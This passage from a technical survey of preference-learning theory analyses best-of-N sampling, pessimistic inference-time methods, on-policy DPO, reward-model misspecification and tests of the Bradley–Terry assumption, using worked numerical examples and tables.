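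$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

No term in the regret bound grows with $N$. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the regret matches the general lower bound up to a constant. Real performance may still fall as $N$ rises if, at smaller $N$, it was better than the regret bound guarantees.

For $C=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the ideal $\beta$ is 0.035 and the required $N$ is of order 28, close to the roughly 25 candidates that minimise the best-of-$N$ bound. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that any sampling method with the optimal regret needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples. Imitating the KL policy in the same way would take about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ samples, which is impractical at this $\beta$.

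In practice, $\beta$ is hard to choose because $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are unknown and differ between prompts. The last row of the table above shows what happens if $\beta$ is too small.

They tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Four open reward models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored responses from several small language models. For each prompt they generated 20,000 responses and resampled from them. These are the percentage gains in accuracy over the reference policy for one of the language models, Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

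| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism beats best-of-$N$ in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only the difference on GSM8K with the weakest reward model is clearly larger than the reported error margins. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang, Block and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ in each case but kept $N$ fixed at 8,192. A smaller $N$ would have helped best-of-$N$ where it over-optimised. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because every task has right and wrong answers, and the theory predicts that a tuned best-of-$N$ does well on such tasks.

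The experiments give stronger support to the claim about scaling. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising.

### Measuring success by win rate

Block, who co-wrote that analysis, later argued that it was too harsh on best-of-$N$. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that developers often judge a chatbot by how often its answers beat another model's, and that reward models learn from comparisons too. They therefore measure a policy by its win rate against the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of response pairs from the reference policy that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with some disagreements about ties counting half. Doubling every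 reward estimate changes neither measure.

With these measures, the regret of best-of-$N$ is of order

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac1{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}+\mathcal E_M,\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}.$$

Here $\mathcal E_M$ is the excess probability from the end of the previous section, the amount by which the comparison policy's probabilities exceed $M$ times the reference probabilities, summed over responses. Sriraman and Block also prove that every sampling method has a problem on which it loses at least about $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal E_M$, for the $M$ that minimises this sum. Tuned best-of-$N$ is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In terms of the average coefficient $C$, its regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$.

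A high win rate is easier for best-of-$N$ to achieve than a high average reward, because win rate depends only on how responses rank. If the reward model is perfect and there are no ties, best-of-$N$ beats a fresh response from the reference policy with probability $N/(N+1)$. With nine candidates it already wins 90% of the time, so finding an extremely rare, excellent response can add at most 10 percentage points. That same response might contribute more to average reward than all the others combined. The lower bounds for average reward rely on such responses, which barely affect win rate.

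The conclusion therefore depends on what the developer wants. Suppose one response in 1,000 proves a theorem, and the others fail but differ in elegance. The most elegant failed proof still wins over 99% of comparisons. Sriraman and Block prove that a small $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ cannot guarantee a small loss of average reward.

Best-of-$N$ can still over-optimise. On the prompt with three responses, its win rate falls from 66% at $N=4$ to 26% at $N=100$. Sriraman and Block propose a smoothed version that avoids this by drawing $N$ responses and returning a random one from the top $\lceil N/M\rceil$ instead of the best one. With $N=1{,}000$ and $M=10$, it chooses from the top 100.

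As $N$ grows, the smoothed method approaches the reference policy restricted to its top $1/M$ of responses by estimated reward. No response can become more than $M$ times as likely as before, whatever $N$ is. The regret is of order

$$\mathcal E_M+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\frac1N,$$

so extra samples can only improve the bound. For the three responses with $M=4$, it gives C 4% of the time and has a win rate of 67%. Its average true reward is 0.768, almost the same as for InferenceTimePessimism with $\beta=0.1$, and it needs no threshold for rewards or acceptance test. The developer still has to choose $M$. Sriraman and Block also construct problems in which the chi-squared method, even with the best $\beta$, has a win-rate regret larger than theirs by any chosen factor.

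Public benchmarks usually measure win rates against another model, not the reference policy. The guarantees extend to this case if the other model never assigns a response more than $L$ times its probability under the reference policy, but the error term is then multiplied by $L$. This condition is hard to meet for long texts, because density ratios multiply across tokens. The sampling term of the smoothed method also rises from $1/N$ to $\sqrt{M/N}$, which for $N=1{,}000$ and $M=10$ is 0.1 instead of 0.001.

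### New data from the improving policy

All the methods so far work with the coverage they are given, but collecting new comparisons from the current policy can improve that coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses the simplest version, on-policy DPO, which, unlike SE-POPO, has no exploration bonus. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, raters compare them, and DPO fits the next policy to the new comparisons. A better policy produces more relevant responses, and comparing those allows a more accurate fit. The repeated refitting analysed for rewards in Besov spaces relies on the same effect.

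The result concerns policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi}$ with known features $\phi$. The aim is to recover the parameter $\theta^*$ of the optimal policy under the KL penalty. Let $R$ bound the size of $\theta^*$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose parameter is within $r$ of $\theta^*$. This is a feature-based coefficient, which equals 1 at $r=0$ and is never more than $e^{2r}$. If one round starts at distance $r_k$ and collects $n$ comparisons, the next distance satisfies

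$$r_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

Take $R=5$, $C(r)=e^{2r}$ and batches of 22,000 comparisons, and set the hidden constant to 1.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.0069 |

With fixed data, the coefficient stays at 22,000. The same 66,000 comparisons would leave a distance of 0.58, and reducing it to 0.0069 would take about 470 million.

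To bring the distance down to $\epsilon$, any method that uses fixed data needs at least about $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about $C(R)\log(R/\epsilon)$ or $R^2/\epsilon^2$, whichever is larger. At high precision, the number of comparisons it needs still grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies that term. For $R=5$, $C(R)=22{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, on-policy DPO needs 250,000 comparisons and fixed data need 220 million, again ignoring constants.

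The theorem needs several conditions:

- Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy class contains the target policy.
- The target policy's own responses vary in every feature direction.
- $C(r)$ grows regularly with $r$. Replacing it with the bound $e^{2r}$ always satisfies this condition, but may overstate the data needed.
- The weight of the KL penalty is about $1/R$, so that the rewards stay bounded. Otherwise the exponential cost of a wide reward range comes back.
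- Every batch has at least about $C(R)$ comparisons.

For $R=5$ and ten features, the hidden constants multiply $C(r_k)/n$ by at least 7 million, so the theorem is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for estimating how much data is needed.

It also suggests how to divide a budget between rounds. The first batch must be large enough to overcome poor coverage, and the last large enough to give the required precision. If $C(r)$ grows faster than $r^2$ by a factor of some power of $r$, the batches in between can shrink steadily, and the total size of all the batches is of the same order as that of the first and last alone.

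### When the starting policy almost never succeeds

On-policy learning cannot improve coverage of a good response until a batch contains that response or another that shares its features. If the reference policy produces the only good response once in a million samples, as in the earlier example, a batch of 10,000 comparisons has only a 2% chance of containing it. If the first batch contains neither, training on its labels won't teach the next policy to produce the good response more often, so the following batch will probably miss it too.

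The number of samples needed to begin, roughly $C(R)$, can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. At a penalty weight of 0.05, $R$ is about 20 and $C(R)$ can be of order $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a way round this for known features. Half the comparisons in each round come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, chosen in advance to cover every feature direction evenly. Two rounds are then enough, with on the order of $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons for $d$ features and no dependence on the starting policy's coverage. (The error measure here weights each direction by how much the target policy's responses vary in it.)

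The approach works if the good response combines features that other responses also have, as the correct and polite answer in the previous section does. If every response needs its own feature, $d$ is the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. The construction also requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

On-policy DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three rounds, while three passes through fixed data raised it to 41.3%. In a summarisation test, DPO on fixed data stopped improving after the first pass and sometimes got worse, while the on-policy version kept improving for five rounds. But the on-policy runs received newly labelled responses in every round, while the fixed-data runs reused those from the first. The summarisation test therefore doesn't show which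 method learns more from the same number of labels, which is the comparison in the theorem.

Reward models supplied the labels in these experiments. New comparisons labelled this way improve coverage of the policy's responses, but the policy learns the labeller's preferences, including any labelling mistakes on those responses.

Repeated rounds can also weaken the penalty unintentionally. Some methods measure each round's KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. If every round is solved exactly with the same reward and penalty weight $\beta$, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{K\hat r/\beta}$. Five rounds at $\beta=0.5$ therefore give the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$, and further rounds push it towards whichever response has the highest estimated reward. One such method, REBEL, peaked at 43.8% on AlpacaEval after three rounds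 and fell to 42.9% after five. A variant that subtracts the reward already in the current policy was still improving when it reached 44.1%.

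## When the model is misspecified and the data shift

Misspecification and poor coverage do more damage together than separately. If the function class contains the true reward, poor coverage only raises the number of samples needed. If the class contains only a close approximation of the true reward but the policy stays close to the data, the total error stays about as small as the approximation error. When both problems occur, the distribution shift can multiply the approximation error, which more data cannot remove.

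The table gives the largest mean squared error that least squares can have under the new policy with unlimited data. "Shift" means that the uniform coverage coefficient $C_\infty$ is 100.

| | No shift | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Class contains the true reward | 0 | 0 |
| Some function is within 0.05 of it everywhere | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

### How least squares amplifies a small error

Amortila and colleagues call the last entry misspecification amplification. Suppose some function $\bar r$ in the class is within $\varepsilon_\infty$ of the true reward for every prompt and response. The earlier bound for a misspecified class limits the squared error of least squares on the training distribution to $3\varepsilon_\infty^2$ plus a stochastic term. A new policy can multiply both by $C_\infty$, so, up to constants,

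$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;C_\infty\,\varepsilon_\infty^2+C_\infty\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Only the second term vanishes as $n$ grows. Amortila and colleagues prove that least squares can do this badly even with a class of two functions, although $\bar r$ itself has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon_\infty^2$ under every policy.

In their construction the scores are coin flips between 0 and 1, so the true reward is 0.5 everywhere. One function always predicts 0.55. The other is exact on 99% of the data and off by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Both have a training error of 0.0025, since $0.05^2=0.01\times0.5^2$. If the policy produces only responses from that 1%, then $C_\infty=100$, and the first function's error stays at 0.0025 while the second's rises to 0.25. Least squares picks the second function if it is off by slightly less than 0.5 on that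 1%, because its training error is then lower.

More data can make the wrong choice more likely. If the rival's error is 0.4 instead, least squares picks it about two-thirds of the time with 1,000 scores and about 98% of the time with 20,000.

The wrong choice does no harm in this construction because all responses are equally good. It can do harm when responses differ in quality, as in the earlier three-response example, where least squares selected the model that was wrong about C.

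*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) studies the same problem when the learner chooses which inputs to label. It splits the new error into the squared error of $\bar r$, the squared distance between $\hat r$ and $\bar r$, and a cross term that can be positive or negative. In the two-function example these are 0.0025, 0.2025 and 0.045, so most of the new error comes from the distance between $\hat r$ and $\bar r$.

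Several familiar remedies don't solve the problem:

- **Averaging functions.** Audibert's star algorithm can mix the two functions. It settles on equal weights, which leaves an error of 0.076 under the new policy, still 30 times that of the good function.
- **Minimising the largest residual.** This can fail even without misspecification. If a response scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct estimate of 0.25 has a largest residual of 0.75, so the method prefers an estimate of 0.5.
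- **Reweighting the data by density ratios.** This works if the developer knows the new distribution in advance, but the policy usually depends on the fitted reward model.
- **Pessimism.** A chi-squared penalty replaces $C_\infty$ with the comparison policy's average coefficient $C$, which may be much smaller. The regret bound still contains $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_\infty$, however.

A larger network reduces the worst-case error $\varepsilon_\infty$, which has to fall tenfold to offset $C_\infty=100$. At the approximation rate given earlier for smooth functions, this takes 100,000 times as many weights in ten dimensions with smoothness 2.

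### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues propose a different way to fit the function. Write $z_i$ for a prompt and response together and $s_i$ for its score. Disagreement-based regression chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{g\in\mathcal R}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big\{|f(z_i)-g(z_i)|\ge\tau\big\}\Big[(f(z_i)-s_i)^2-(g(z_i)-s_i)^2\Big].$$

The method compares each candidate $f$ with every other candidate $g$, using only samples where their predictions differ by at least $\tau$. For each $f$, it finds the largest margin by which any $g$ outperforms it, then returns the $f$ for which this margin is smallest.

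With $\tau=3\varepsilon_\infty=0.15$, the two functions in the example differ by only 0.05 on 99% of the data, so those samples are left out of the comparison. On the other 1% they differ by about 0.45, and the good function fits much better there. The rival's many tiny advantages can no longer offset its few large errors.

The general argument has three steps.

1. Wherever $f$ differs from $\bar r$ by at least $2\varepsilon_\infty$, it must be at least $\varepsilon_\infty$ from the true reward. So $\bar r$ is at least as accurate on every sample that counts and, apart from sampling noise, loses to no rival.
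2. The method could have returned $\bar r$, so the function it does return cannot lose by much to any rival, including $\bar r$.
3. Wherever the returned function is more than $4\varepsilon_\infty$ from the truth, it differs from $\bar r$ by more than $\tau$ and loses to it. Such inputs must therefore become rare in the data as $n$ grows, and a policy can make them at most $C_\infty$ times more common.

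The result is

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]\;\le\;17\,\varepsilon_\infty^2+O\!\left(C_\infty\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

$C_\infty$ now multiplies only the term that vanishes as the sample grows. With $\varepsilon_\infty=0.05$ and $C_\infty=100$, the limit is 0.0425 instead of 0.25. But for $C_\infty$ below 17, least squares has the better guarantee in the limit. The required sample is also large. For a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and the same $C_\infty$, the constants in the proof give a stochastic term of 0.009 at 10 million scores.

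Even then, the regret guarantee is modest. An error of 0.0425 under both the learned and the comparison policy allows a regret of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same calculation for least squares gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale. The data must also cover every policy that training could produce, because the stochastic term still contains $C_\infty$.

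The developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon_\infty$, because Amortila and colleagues show how to choose $\tau$ from the data by trying a series of doubling thresholds. But the class must be close to the true reward at every input. If it is close only on average, it might contain only the bad rival, and any method that returns a member of the class would then have to return that rival.

### The cost for a neural network

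When the list of candidate functions is finite, disagreement-based regression compares every pair, which means about 500 billion pairs for a million candidates. With neural networks, one network would have to minimise the objective while a second, the one it is compared with, maximised it. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear computationally tractable, mainly because the filter makes the objective non-smooth and non-convex.

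The lack of smoothness seems fixable. A filter that rose gradually from 0 at a disagreement of $3\varepsilon_\infty$ to 1 at $4\varepsilon_\infty$ would preserve the argument but raise the constant from 17 to 26. The search for a rival is harder to fix. If it gets stuck and misses every rival as strong as $\bar r$, the second step of the argument fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers finite classes and squared loss. Amortila and colleagues leave infinite classes and other losses, such as the Bradley–Terry likelihood, to future work, and leave open how often amplification occurs in practice. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) analyses misspecification under covariate shift for kernel methods, which resemble very wide networks with fixed features. For learning from fixed data more generally, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025)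 still lists misspecification as poorly understood and reports no sharp results for tractable algorithms.

### Linear features and unavoidable amplification

Some lower bounds seem to contradict the guarantee for disagreement-based regression. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz consider a learner that chooses which responses to score and sees each true reward without noise. Each response has $d$ known features, and some linear function of them is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every response.

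With about 11,000 features, a million responses can have feature vectors of length 1 such that the inner product of any two is at most 0.1 in absolute value. If one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the linear function whose weights equal that response's features gives it 1 and every other response between −0.1 and 0.1. So some linear function is within 0.1 of the true reward everywhere, whichever response has reward 1. But a score of 0 rules out only the response that received it, so the learner needs about 500,000 queries on average to find the one with reward 1. If the reward were exactly linear, 11,000 well-chosen queries would be enough.

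A learner that accepts a larger error needs far fewer queries. Lattimore and colleagues prove that about $4d\log\log d$ well-chosen queries are enough to find a response within roughly $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.001$, about 630 queries limit the loss to about 0.03, however many responses there are. Getting much closer to $\varepsilon$ can take a number of queries exponential in $d$, so an efficient learner cannot avoid a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

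Their argument builds on *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which studies problems with $H$ steps. If $d$-dimensional linear features approximate the value functions with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, a learner may need a number of attempts exponential in $H$, even if it knows exactly how actions change the state.

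The two results assume different kinds of coverage. Lattimore and colleagues' efficient learner scores a few hundred responses and extrapolates to the rest through their features, so the density ratio for most responses is infinite. Disagreement-based regression assumes a finite density ratio for every response the policy uses. If the data spread evenly over a million responses, a policy that always gives one of them has $C_\infty$ of a million, and keeping the stochastic term small takes many millions of samples. Amortila and colleagues conclude that amplification can be avoided when density ratios are bounded, but not when the data cover only the feature directions.

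Reward models for long texts are probably closer to the second case, because density ratios multiply across tokens. Such models have to extrapolate through features.

### Reward learning and DPO under misspecification

Two-stage RLHF uses one class for the reward model and another for the policy. DPO uses only the policy class, which also determines its implicit rewards. The two methods can therefore fail in different situations.

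Nika and colleagues compare them in the linear setting described earlier, with $d_R$ reward features, $d_P$ policy features and exact optimisation. The best linear reward is within $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the true one everywhere. The regret against the best policy has three parts, shown here without constants or coverage factors.

| Source of loss | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{best}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | The same |
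| Finite data | $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
| Misspecified reward | $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ | The smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ and $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi^*_\beta)$ |

In the last row, $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimal policy under the true reward and the KL penalty, and $\pi_\theta$ is its best approximation in the policy class.

The finite-data term for RLHF doesn't contain $\beta$, so a developer can weaken the penalty without worsening this bound. With DPO, a weaker penalty increases the finite-data term, and the best $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. For $n=10{,}000$ comparisons, 100 reward features and $d_P=1{,}000$ policy features, the terms are then 0.1 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO.

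Nika and colleagues conclude from the third row that misspecification adds a constant error to RLHF, while DPO can make its added error vanish by lowering $\beta$ as the data grow. This depends on their condition that the divergence stays bounded. The term $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi^*_\beta)$ is exactly how far $\pi_\theta$ falls below $\pi^*_\beta$ in the penalised objective, and it need not shrink with $\beta$. For example, if two responses have rewards 1 and 0 and the policy class can only pick each with equal probability, the term is 0.43 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.49 at $\beta=0.01$, because the divergence grows about as fast as $\beta$ falls. They also assume that the policy class contains $\pi^*_\beta$, which makes the term zero. Their comparison therefore shows that DPO avoids the errors caused by a misspecified reward class when its own policy class contains $\pi^*_\beta$.

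Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out the other combinations in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equally good | DPO at least as good |
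| Policy class does not | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

In the lower left cell, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy. DPO may find a different policy, because it chooses the one whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy does not always remove this difference. In the lower right cell, the two methods give equally good policies if the reward class matches DPO's implicit rewards. DPO with new comparisons can then outperform both, because the new data change which responses must be fitted accurately.

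Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be misspecified than a reward class of the same size. A policy that writes one token at a time has to predict the reward of every possible continuation, whereas a reward model only scores the finished text. They cite a 2022 system that combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Experiments testing these predictions used a 774-million-parameter language model and treated another reward model as the true reward. RLHF with the exact reward did better than DPO when half the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the policy was unrestricted but only the last layers of the reward model were trained. However, DPO collected new comparisons during training, so these results don't isolate the effect of misspecification on a fixed dataset.

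The same anticipation can make DPO need more data than reward learning even when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token. With $n$ comparisons, reward learning can achieve a squared error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is of order $d/n$. They cite evidence that about 4% to 8% of features matter in practice. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, reward learning's error is smaller by a factor of only 2.4, ignoring constants. Achieving that rate also requires an estimator that is hard to compute. The computationally efficient alternative has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which in this example exceeds DPO's error once there are more than about 10,000 comparisons.

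### DPO as a projection

When the policy class is too small, DPO returns a wrong policy that depends on which pairs the raters compare, even if their preferences are consistent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO with unlimited data projects the true reward onto the implicit rewards that its policy class can express, just as the Bradley–Terry fit projects cyclic preferences onto a single reward.

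In the example, responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3. The learned policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Whenever B is more likely than C, A is therefore less likely than C. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$.

| Method and data | A | B | C | True reward | Minus KL penalty |
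|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A–C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A–B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons B–C | 2% | 87% | 12% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, equal shares | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 24% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When raters mostly compare A with C, DPO raises A's probability to match their preferences, which makes B, the best response, the least likely. The resulting policy is worse than the reference policy, even with unlimited data and preferences that all come from the true reward.

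Gopalan and colleagues say this shows that good coverage isn't sufficient, since no policy has a density ratio above 3. Coverage is good for single responses, but very poor for the pairs A–B and B–C. If the reward were realisable, unlimited data would make up for this. Here, misspecification and lopsided comparisons together cause the harm, and giving each pair an equal share of the data removes most of it.

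Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty keeps these numbers from changing which policy would be optimal, to a first approximation near the reference policy. In the example, A and B must receive the same adjustment. Adding 1.5 to both, with $\theta=-0.5$, matches every win probability exactly, so the result no longer depends on each pair's share of the data. At $\beta=1$ this gives the policy in the A–B row, which is slightly worse than the RLHF policy. The difference disappears as $\beta$ grows, the case their theorem covers.

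In one test, training an 8-billion-parameter model on general preference data raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller after training on part of MMLU-Pro itself, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. These comparisons include other direct methods but not two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it is designed to recover.

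## Which assumptions can be checked against data

Data can refute several of these assumptions but confirm very few. For example, one pair of responses can show that an assumed reward range is too narrow, but no number of comparisons can show that it is wide enough.

### Coverage of a known policy

A developer can compute the probability a language model assigns to any text. Someone with access to both the policy $\pi$ and the reference policy can therefore estimate $C$ by sampling responses from $\pi$ and averaging their density ratios.

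Rare responses can dominate this average. In an earlier example, the policy gave 1% probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million draws, so $C$ was 101. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing that response, and the estimate is then 0.99. Every ratio in such a sample is the same, so there is no sign of the error. The estimate is 101 if the response appears once and 201 if it appears twice.

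The regularised policy with normally distributed rewards and $\beta=1/4$ is a less contrived case. Half of its coefficient of 8.9 million comes from responses that the policy produces about once in 32,000 draws, so a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of them.

High estimates are more reliable than low ones. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true $C$ at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 2,000 is therefore good evidence that $C$ is at least 100, but an estimate of 1 is weak evidence of good coverage.

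Developers can also reweight stored responses from the reference policy. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes that the variance of the resulting estimates depends on the second moment of the density ratio, which is $C$. So $N$ stored responses are equivalent to only about $N/C$ fresh ones, a number called the effective sample size. An effective sample size computed from the stored responses can't fall below 1, so 10,000 responses can't give an estimate of $C$ above 10,000.

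Best-of-$N$ needs no such estimate. Without ties, its coefficient is exactly $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$, whatever the reward model.

These calculations require the probabilities under the distribution that produced the data. If people wrote the responses, nobody knows those probabilities, and *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that KL divergence and the distribution of the density ratio then generally cannot be estimated. For comparisons among a fixed list of responses, a developer can at least check the coverage condition of Luo and colleagues by computing how well the compared pairs connect the list.

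### Coverage of an unknown good policy

The best policy's density ratios are unknown because the policy itself is unknown. For tasks with checkable answers, repeated sampling gives indirect evidence about coverage. If the reference policy is correct with probability $p$, the policy that samples only its correct answers has a coverage coefficient of $1/p$, and $N$ draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. A thousand failures in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is below 0.3% and the coefficient is above 330, but they can't establish whether $p$ is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

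*TailSFT* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changes this kind of coverage. It divides the total coverage lost by the total gained, only on problems that the base model can already solve. The calculation requires just the base model and one fine-tuning run.

Essays and advice have no known correct answer to compare against. Sampling can show how often the reference policy matches the best response found so far, but a much better response may never have been sampled.

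### Separating misspecification from label noise

The 70% agreement between reward models and human verdicts, mentioned earlier, could mean that the model is perfect and raters pick the better response 70% of the time, or that raters are always right and the model is wrong about 30% of pairs. A second verdict on each pair would distinguish these extremes, because two independent raters would agree 58% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

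With numerical scores, a second label removes the noise exactly. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent scores for a response that the model was not trained on. Their errors average to zero and are unrelated, so

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat r-s_1)(\hat r-s_2)\big]=(\hat r-r^*)^2.$$

The average of this product over held-out responses estimates the squared error $\varepsilon^2$, excluding label noise. If $\varepsilon^2$ stops falling as the training data grow, the remainder is approximation error or optimisation error. Training a larger network, or training the same one for longer, can help distinguish the two.

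No test on held-out data can show that a model is close to the target at every input. If a model makes no large error on 10,000 held-out responses, we can be 95% confident that large errors have a probability below about 0.03% under the data distribution, but optimising against the model could still produce responses with such errors. A second label would not reveal a bias that all raters share, because the average score would include it too.

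### Tests of a single reward

Preference data can be tested against three increasingly strict conditions. The weakest is that majority preferences form no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without ties, this condition holds if and only if some reward ranks every pair as the majority does. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate over C is at least the larger of those two win rates. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, since it requires the log odds of A beating C to equal the sum of the log odds of A beating B and of B beating C. The earlier example, with win rates of 60% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 60% for A over C, meets only the weakest condition.

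These tests can find a violation only if some of the comparisons form a closed loop. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that, for numerical comparisons, a single reward fits the average results exactly if the compared pairs form a tree. They also show that when raters compare every pair $m$ times, the average squared misfit approaches the true cyclic part plus $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With $m=1$, there are no repeated comparisons from which to estimate $\sigma^2$ separately.

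Some datasets would pass a test of transitivity because of how they were built. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preference judgements about long answers. The preferences in its largest source come from online votes, and one comment counts as better than another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Scores are numbers, so these preferences can't form a cycle, even if individual readers' preferences do.

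The largest test so far is *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. Xing had already found slightly more cyclic variation in Chatbot Arena votes than noise explains. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues estimated a factor that multiplies the Bradley–Terry log odds for pairs of related models, relative to pairs of unrelated ones. The factor would be 1 if Bradley–Terry held. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals for the larger dataset.

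| Relation between the two models | Votes from 2023–24 | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Same laboratory | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models imply a win rate of 60.3%. A test on the much smaller 2025 dataset also rejects equal multiples ($p=0.004$). Near-copies differ in only a few details, which may make the better one easier to spot. Xing's explanation of uneven attention predicts the opposite for pairs that are hard to tell apart.

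The exact Bradley–Terry formula does not hold for whole language models in these votes. The failure matters little in practice, since correcting for it barely changes the ranking, and it may not carry over to reward models, which score single responses to a given prompt. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at human preferences between summaries, where pairs from the same policy had a multiple of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training split alone.

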